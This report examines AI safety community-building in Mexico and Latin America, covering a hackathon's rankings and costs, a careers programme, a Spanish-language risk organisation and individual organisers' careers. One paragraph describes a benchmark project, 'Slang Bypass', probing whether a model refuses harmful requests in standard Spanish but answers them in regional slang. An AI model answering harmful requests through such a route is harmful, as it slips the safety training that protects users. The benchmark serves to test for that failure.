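The organisers spent about three months preparing and gave introductory talks before the event. On the first day they also held a three-hour practice hackathon, where many participants expected to build a product prototype, as at an ordinary hackathon, and mentors had to steer them towards a research question. The organisers believed the talks clearly improved the proposals, but they had no comparison group.

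Two of the projects dealt directly with language and law, but the organisers' report gives only their titles. "Slang Bypass" was a benchmark, or standard test, of alignment failures in regional Mexican Spanish. The concern is presumably that a model might refuse a harmful request in standard Spanish but answer it in local slang, because its safety training contained few examples of that slang.

"Filtrum-Safety" was about legal hallucinations, which are laws or cases that a model invents. It used retrieval-augmented generation, in which a program searches a set of documents and gives the model relevant passages to base its answer on. The team designed it to work with any language model in civil-law countries such as Mexico, where written codes are the main source of law. Both problems are good subjects for a Mexican team because researchers elsewhere are less likely to notice them.

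### How good were the projects?

Of the 19 Mexican entries, one reached the top 20% of the global ranking and four reached the top half. AI Safety México and colleagues called this notable for a group with almost no experience, but about nine or ten of 19 average entries would have reached the top half. If each entry had an even chance of doing so, four or fewer would succeed only about 1% of the time.

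The calculation depends on how many Mexican entries were in the ranking. *Running the Bogotá hub of Apart's Global South AI Safety Hackathon* (Gelves, 2026) uses Apart's internal catalogue, which ranked 216 scored submissions. It lists 14 Mexican projects, nine for Mérida and five for Guadalajara. Teams reported their own locations, and the 17 host cities account for only about 130 of the 216 submissions, so the other five Mexican teams may have entered a different location or none. With 14 entries, we would expect about seven in the top half, and four or fewer would happen about 9% of the time. Whether the count is 14 or 19, the Mexican projects did somewhat worse than average.

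Inexperience is only part of the explanation, because beginners were common elsewhere too. Most participants in Bogotá had never done AI safety research, yet their teams did far better:

| | Mexico | Bogotá |
|---|---:|---:|
| Participants | 65 | 33 |
| Projects | 19 | 11 |
| Projects in the global top 20% | 1 | 6 |
| Regional winners | 0 | 2 |
| Cost per participant | $35 | $104 |
| Cost per project | about $120 | about $310 |

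Gelves, who organised the Bogotá site, accepted about 60 of 179 applicants. Each applicant had to propose a specific problem and a first approach to it, and Gelves favoured people who had already engaged with AI safety. The Mexican organisers were aiming at newcomers. An open event introduces more people to the subject than a selective one but usually produces weaker reports, so the ranking is a poor measure of how well the Mexican team achieved its main aim.

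Beginners finished projects in a weekend with help from mentors, which is an achievement, but most of those projects ranked in the lower half. This counts against the conclusion that earlier experience mattered less than expected.

Apart chose one Mexican project for its fellowship, which helps teams continue their research after the weekend. The project, whose title begins *Protección de la soberanía* ("Protecting sovereignty"), proposes a way to measure how vulnerable a middle power is to AI, along with regulations to protect it. The selection is more encouraging than the ranking because Apart judged that the team's work deserved more time.

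The cost of $35 per participant is low even for an event of this kind. It mainly covered food and logistics, because the venues were free and the organisers were volunteers. Apart also paid centrally for the judging, prizes and online platform. The list of organisers, speakers, judges, mentors and volunteers had 42 entries, or about two for every three participants. Another group could match this cost only if it found as many people willing to help for free.

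### Why so much happened outside the capital

All but three of the hackathon's participants attended in Mérida or Guadalajara, and the survey and the UPY internship were in Yucatán. Mexico City had the ITAM fellowship and still has the annual conference, but there is no comparable public record of local people doing AI safety projects through either.

The universities mainly contributed time and students. UPY let students study AI safety as part of their required internships. UPY and CentroGeo gave the two survey interns two months for their project. UPY and the Universidad de Guadalajara also supplied most of the hackathon's participants. This support requires few resources from a university and is valuable to a volunteer group, which otherwise has to compete with classes and paid work for students' time.

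In Guadalajara, a Jalisco state innovation centre provided the venue. The organisers had made contact with it while looking for judges and speakers, and the state government also supplied a judge. Other judges came from CentroGeo, the mathematics centre CIMAT, the applied mathematics institute IIMAS, LawZero and AI Safety Canada. AI Safety México and colleagues wrote that the Jalisco government and the three Mexican research centres had since engaged with the work, but gave no details of any funding or joint project.

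IIMAS and CentroGeo, which have branches in Yucatán, have their headquarters in Mexico City, and some mentors had research experience at the Instituto Politécnico Nacional, which is also based there. A similar programme in the capital would therefore have plenty of experts to ask. In Mérida, the same few people kept organising the activities. Tenorio led the course, advised the survey and mentored at the hackathon, and Valdivia went from survey intern to the hackathon's head of operations in about a year.

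## Which Latin Americans moved into AI safety, and did the community help them?

Tenorio and Valdivia work on AI safety in Mexico through a volunteer group. The Latin Americans with the longest public records in the field come from Chile and Colombia. Most of them led an effective altruism group before taking a job or a training place with an organisation abroad.

### Organisers who moved into the field

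Sevilla credited four organisers, including Agustín Covarrubias, with starting the university groups in Santiago and Bogotá. In February 2023 the Chilean group ran an AI safety hackathon, possibly the first in South America. *Chilean AIS Hackathon Retrospective* (Covarrubias, 2023) reports that 40 students of very different skill levels submitted 13 projects. The organisers brought in remote mentors and worked with other student organisations. They thought similar introductory events were worth trying, but wished they had explained more clearly how hard each challenge was.

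Covarrubias later led CEA's support for AI safety groups and now co-directs Kairos, an organisation that brings people into the field. In December 2025 its research programme, SPAR, was taking applications for more than 130 projects. The following spring, Covarrubias, co-director Topaz and colleagues argued in *AI Safety's Biggest Talent Gap Isn't Researchers. It's Generalists.* that the field has a greater shortage of people who can do many jobs than of researchers. Covarrubias also claims to be a generalist, and running a student hackathon is good practice for that kind of work.

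Alejandro Acelas took a more technical route. While studying economics at the Universidad de los Andes in Bogotá, Acelas co-founded the university's effective altruism group and led it until February 2023. According to Acelas's CV (2024), Acelas then took part in ARENA, the training programme whose curriculum the Yucatán students later used, followed by a summer research fellowship in Geneva with the Swiss Existential Risk Initiative.

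The Geneva project built on research into superposition, in which a neural network represents more concepts than it has neurons by overlapping them, which makes it hard to tell what any one neuron does. Acelas looked for ways to detect the features that matter most to a model's performance. On a short contract that autumn, Acelas worked on explaining how models carry out algorithmic tasks. For one narrow task, the resulting explanation left 88% less of the model's performance unaccounted for than the best public explanation had.

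Acelas has since moved towards biosecurity, proposing in *AI to screen DNA orders* to use AI to check the customers of companies that make DNA to order. When an order resembles a dangerous sequence, trained staff can spend several hours finding out who wants it and why. The project sought $48,000 and raised $26,000 through the grants programme of *Astral Codex Ten*. In results from April 2026, the best AI system passed 90% of the tests, against about 80% for human screeners. It cut the cost per customer from $14.04 to $1.18, including the cost of a person's time to review the AI's report. This is AI safety only in a broad sense, since the danger comes from biology, but Acelas's earlier work on interpretability clearly belongs to the field.

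Ángela Aristizábal had organised the community in Colombia and a programme for young professionals. By December 2022, as Sevilla noted, Aristizábal was a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford centre that studied threats to humanity's long-term future. Aristizábal then became one of the two main staff members of the ITAM fellowship, which received money from Open Philanthropy. The other was Jaime Andrés Fernández, who had led the Colombian community. The fellowship has since wound down, according to *Latin America in search of its stake in AI safety* (egertonneto, 2026), a survey of the region by a Brazilian who has managed research programmes on technology and democracy. It is unclear what Aristizábal does now.

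Claudette Salinas, who co-led EA México, went into long-term governance, a field adjacent to AI safety. The Oxford profile *Claudette Salinas Leyva*, from the Blavatnik School of Government, describes her as a Mexican lawyer who coordinates a programme on long-term governance at the School of International Futures and has advised the negotiations on the United Nations' Declaration on Future Generations. This work shares effective altruism's concern for people not yet born, but none of it appears to be about AI safety, so she does not count as having moved into that field.

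### How Carreras con Impacto found students

Carreras con Impacto ("Careers with Impact") was the Spanish-speaking community's most direct attempt to change people's careers. It began with the two camps that the coordinators had advertised at universities, one in Mexico in March 2022 and one in Colombia that October. The organisers introduced students to effective altruism and to careers that might improve the long-term future, and mentored the most promising students.

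That December, Sevilla reported that the camps had cost $90,000. About eight participants had changed career or won grants from effective altruism organisations because of the programme, and about 25 had joined local or university groups. Malagón wanted $200,000 to run online and in-person activities in 2023. The targets were for 20 people to get grants or jobs and 120 to join groups. To meet them, the programme would have had to spend slightly less than before on each person placed, at $10,000, and less than half as much on each group member.

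It did not grow quite that way. After Malagón left the coordinator's post, Open Philanthropy paid for the planning of a new programme about global catastrophic risks, which are disasters that could do severe harm across the world. Open Philanthropy's *Carreras con Impacto Mentorship Program and Online Courses* records a further grant of $189,000. That is 94.5% of the sum Malagón had sought, but it was for mentoring and online courses, so the 2023 plan's targets are a poor way to judge its results.

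Carreras con Impacto described the new version in August 2024. It had two phases, an eight-hour introductory course on choosing a career and a 16-hour, eight-week advanced course on catastrophic risks. The organisers received 1,449 applications and accepted 351 students, of whom about two-thirds (roughly 236) finished. Most applicants had no previous connection to effective altruism.

Students could then propose a project. The organisers received 62 proposals and chose 10 for the first mentoring cohort. The students worked at least 10 hours a week for 14 weeks. They started with a question and ended with a report and a specific product, such as a policy proposal. Three of the projects were about AI and three were about communication, including a podcast for Latin American law students by Alba del Valle Moreno Salazar.

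In the AI group, Ana Sofía Jimenez studied what Latin America could learn from European protection of biometric data, such as fingerprints and face scans. Jose Gelvez examined whether a US programme that shares computing resources makes AI research more accessible. Fernando Avalos worked on reproducing research that uses dictionary learning, a method of breaking a language model's internal activity into parts that are easier to interpret. He aimed to produce an open-source version that others could use and check.

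Avalos and Gelvez co-founded AI Safety Initiative Colombia. Avalos has since worked as a research engineer at a Spanish-speaking organisation on catastrophic risks, and posted the announcement of *LANAIS Latin American Network for AI Safety Kick-off*. Avalos is the clearest case of a student who went from the programme into a job and then helped to organise others. Avalos's profile does not give a nationality, so the Colombian group is the best indication of a link to the region.

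In August 2024 the organisers were finishing a second cohort and seeking money for another year. They hoped to add research training with the National Autonomous University of Mexico, especially for technical projects on AI and biology. There appears to be no public record of that training or of what the programme does in 2026.

### What did a career change cost?

Taken at face value, the 2022 camps cost:

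$90,000 ÷ 8 = $11,250 per career change or grant

Sevilla later wrote that the programme was about as cost-efficient as 80,000 Hours, a much larger careers advice organisation, but gave no calculation. Sevilla also disclosed a conflict of interest involving Malagón.

In the original claim, "counterfactually" means that the eight people would not have made the change, or won the grant, without the programme. Nobody can observe what they would have done in 2022 without the camp, so the count of eight depends on somebody's judgement. If half of them would have done so anyway, the cost per person doubles to $22,500.

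There are good reasons to think some would have. The programme looked for talented students who wanted to do good with their careers, and such students tend to find other opportunities. Those opportunities were plentiful in 2022, because effective altruism's funders were spending freely until FTX failed in November. Sevilla's count also came only about two months after the Colombian camp, long enough to win a grant or make a plan but rather short for a change of career.

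The total also counts someone who won a small grant for a summer project the same as someone who left law for a permanent job in AI governance. The $11,250 leaves out what effective altruism organisations later spent on grants to the same people. The camps may still have been a good use of $90,000, since even two lasting careers at $45,000 each might be worth it to a funder. But the reported figures don't show whether the camps led to two lasting careers or eight.

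When the organisers asked students in the first mentoring cohort, 72.7% said they would not have done their project without the programme, and 63.6% said they would not otherwise have learned about catastrophic risks or how to compare the importance of different problems. These percentages are consistent with eight and seven people out of 11. The answer about the project is fairly believable, because students know whether they had planned to spend 140 hours on it. It is much harder for them to know what they would have learned without the programme.

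A more convincing test would be to follow up with the students behind the 52 proposals that the organisers turned down. If those with the best rejected proposals were doing as well two years later as the 10 students who got mentors, the mentoring probably made little difference to the careers of those 10. The comparison would be imperfect, since the organisers presumably chose the stronger proposals, but it would take little more than a few dozen emails.

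### Jobs in Spanish at Riesgos Catastróficos Globales

Riesgos Catastróficos Globales ("Global Catastrophic Risks") was meant to provide some of the jobs that people needed after training. It started as a Spanish-language website in 2021, and its founders included Sevilla and Juan García. In December 2022 it advertised research, policy, management and operations jobs for Spanish speakers. Sevilla argued that the community kept finding promising people who needed a first job to prove themselves.

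The organisation had already run a pilot in Spain, where it wrote a report on how public bodies manage risk and signed a collaboration agreement with Madrid's city hall. It wanted to try the same approach in Mexico, Colombia and Chile. A new team started in early 2023, and the organisation later became the Observatorio de Riesgos Catastróficos Globales (ORCG).

By that December, ORCG had produced four reports and four academic articles. One article reviewed the ways researchers classify AI risks. Another was about how far the European Union's AI Act, which sets stricter rules for riskier uses of AI, also regulates the most advanced models. The team had also published proposals for Spain's regulatory sandbox, in which companies try out AI systems under a regulator's supervision. It sent the United Nations' technology envoy a paper on making the global governance of AI more democratic.

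Most of this AI work was about Europe or the world as a whole, but the Mexican bill that egertonneto examined, led by the governing party, Morena, is modeled on the European law. According to egertonneto's survey, neither this bill nor any other Latin American AI law or bill it covers has a provision on losing control of AI. A group that understood both the European law and catastrophic risk could have helped Mexican legislators, but there is no sign that ORCG advised them. Its clearest success with a Latin American government was in Argentina, where it contributed a chapter on extreme food shortages to work on the national disaster plan for 2024–2030.

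The organisation was repeatedly short of money. At the end of 2022 it had enough for three months and was seeking $733,000 for the following year. Individual donors kept it going, but by June 2023 it had two months' money left, and in August it appealed again. The posts of Mónica Ulloa, who works on policy there, include an "emergency call" for support from around spring 2025. Michelle Bruno, who had led EA México with Salinas, was among its six authors, and Our Future Agenda's *Claudette Salinas Leyva* lists Salinas as a governance affiliate of the organisation, so it did give both leaders a role. According to egertonneto, it was still operating in June 2026, from Spain.

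Someone hired in early 2023 would have spent much of the year unsure whether the job would last until the next season. This is a serious weakness in an organisation meant to help people start careers, though its staff still published a good deal.

### Would they have moved anyway?

According to the CV, Acelas began leading the university group in Bogotá in June 2021. Around that time, the paid coordinators were still applying for their first grant. Sevilla wrote that the coordinators' online courses led to the group, but the courses can hardly be the reason Acelas became interested, though they may well have helped the group grow.

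The group itself may have influenced Acelas's choice of subject. Acelas had earned an honourable mention at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2017, so some kind of technical career was always likely. Until mid-2022, however, Acelas researched political polarisation on Twitter and the spread of disease. The training in AI safety came in 2023, after almost two years of discussing global problems with other effective altruists. That order of events is consistent with the group having had an influence, although ChatGPT's release in late 2022 was also turning many students towards AI.

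The community's help is easier to see in Covarrubias's case. CEA needed someone to support AI safety groups, and Covarrubias had recently organised an AI safety event with one. That experience was highly relevant, and Covarrubias could not have gained it without a group to work with. Aristizábal, by contrast, did much of the work of building the community, so Aristizábal's career is weak evidence of what the community did for newcomers.

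Most of the technical training came from elsewhere. Acelas learned through ARENA and in Geneva. Avalos took a virtual AI safety course open to people far from any local group, and won a place with ML4Good, which runs AI safety bootcamps. Both could have entered the field through remote courses without a Spanish-speaking community, but it would probably have been harder. A student in Bogotá first has to hear about such a course, and knowing somebody who has taken one helps.

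These are also the people whose careers worked out. The coordinators' courses and camps reached roughly 230 people, with those who did both counted twice, and nobody has published what most of them did next. A handful of successes could come from a programme that made a small difference to many people, or from one that happened to meet a few who were already heading into AI safety.

Moving into AI safety has often meant looking outside Latin America. *LATAM Research Fellowship*, a proposal for a 12-week mentoring programme, was based on the observation that most opportunities and resources are in richer countries. Egertonneto's survey similarly found that the region's training programmes mostly send people elsewhere, and that no Latin American university has a laboratory devoted to technical AI safety. It estimates that Open Philanthropy has spent roughly $800,000 on AI safety training and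 groups in the region. If that estimate includes the grants for ITAM and Carreras con Impacto, those two account for more than 70% of it. One of the two programmes has closed.

The international movement sometimes made staying harder. In December 2022 Sevilla described two Spanish-speaking organisers who wanted to do research in subjects they had trained in. A grantmaker suggested translating effective altruism texts as one option, though neither had expertise in translation, and then put their application on hold. Others told them to move to the movement's main hubs for experience and legitimacy. A reader replied that funders reject good people all the time and that nobody could judge the case without seeing the proposal. That is a fair point about the funding decision, but it does not explain the suggestion that they translate texts instead.

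Researchers can now work on AI safety in Buenos Aires instead of leaving. The city's AI safety group has a couple of hundred members, and a related scholarship gives students six months of mentoring and a stipend to work towards a first paper. Members have published on how to monitor a model's written reasoning and on using debates between AI systems to help people supervise them. But egertonneto observed that even there, researchers do much of the work in hackathons and as volunteers, with no permanent institution to employ them afterwards.
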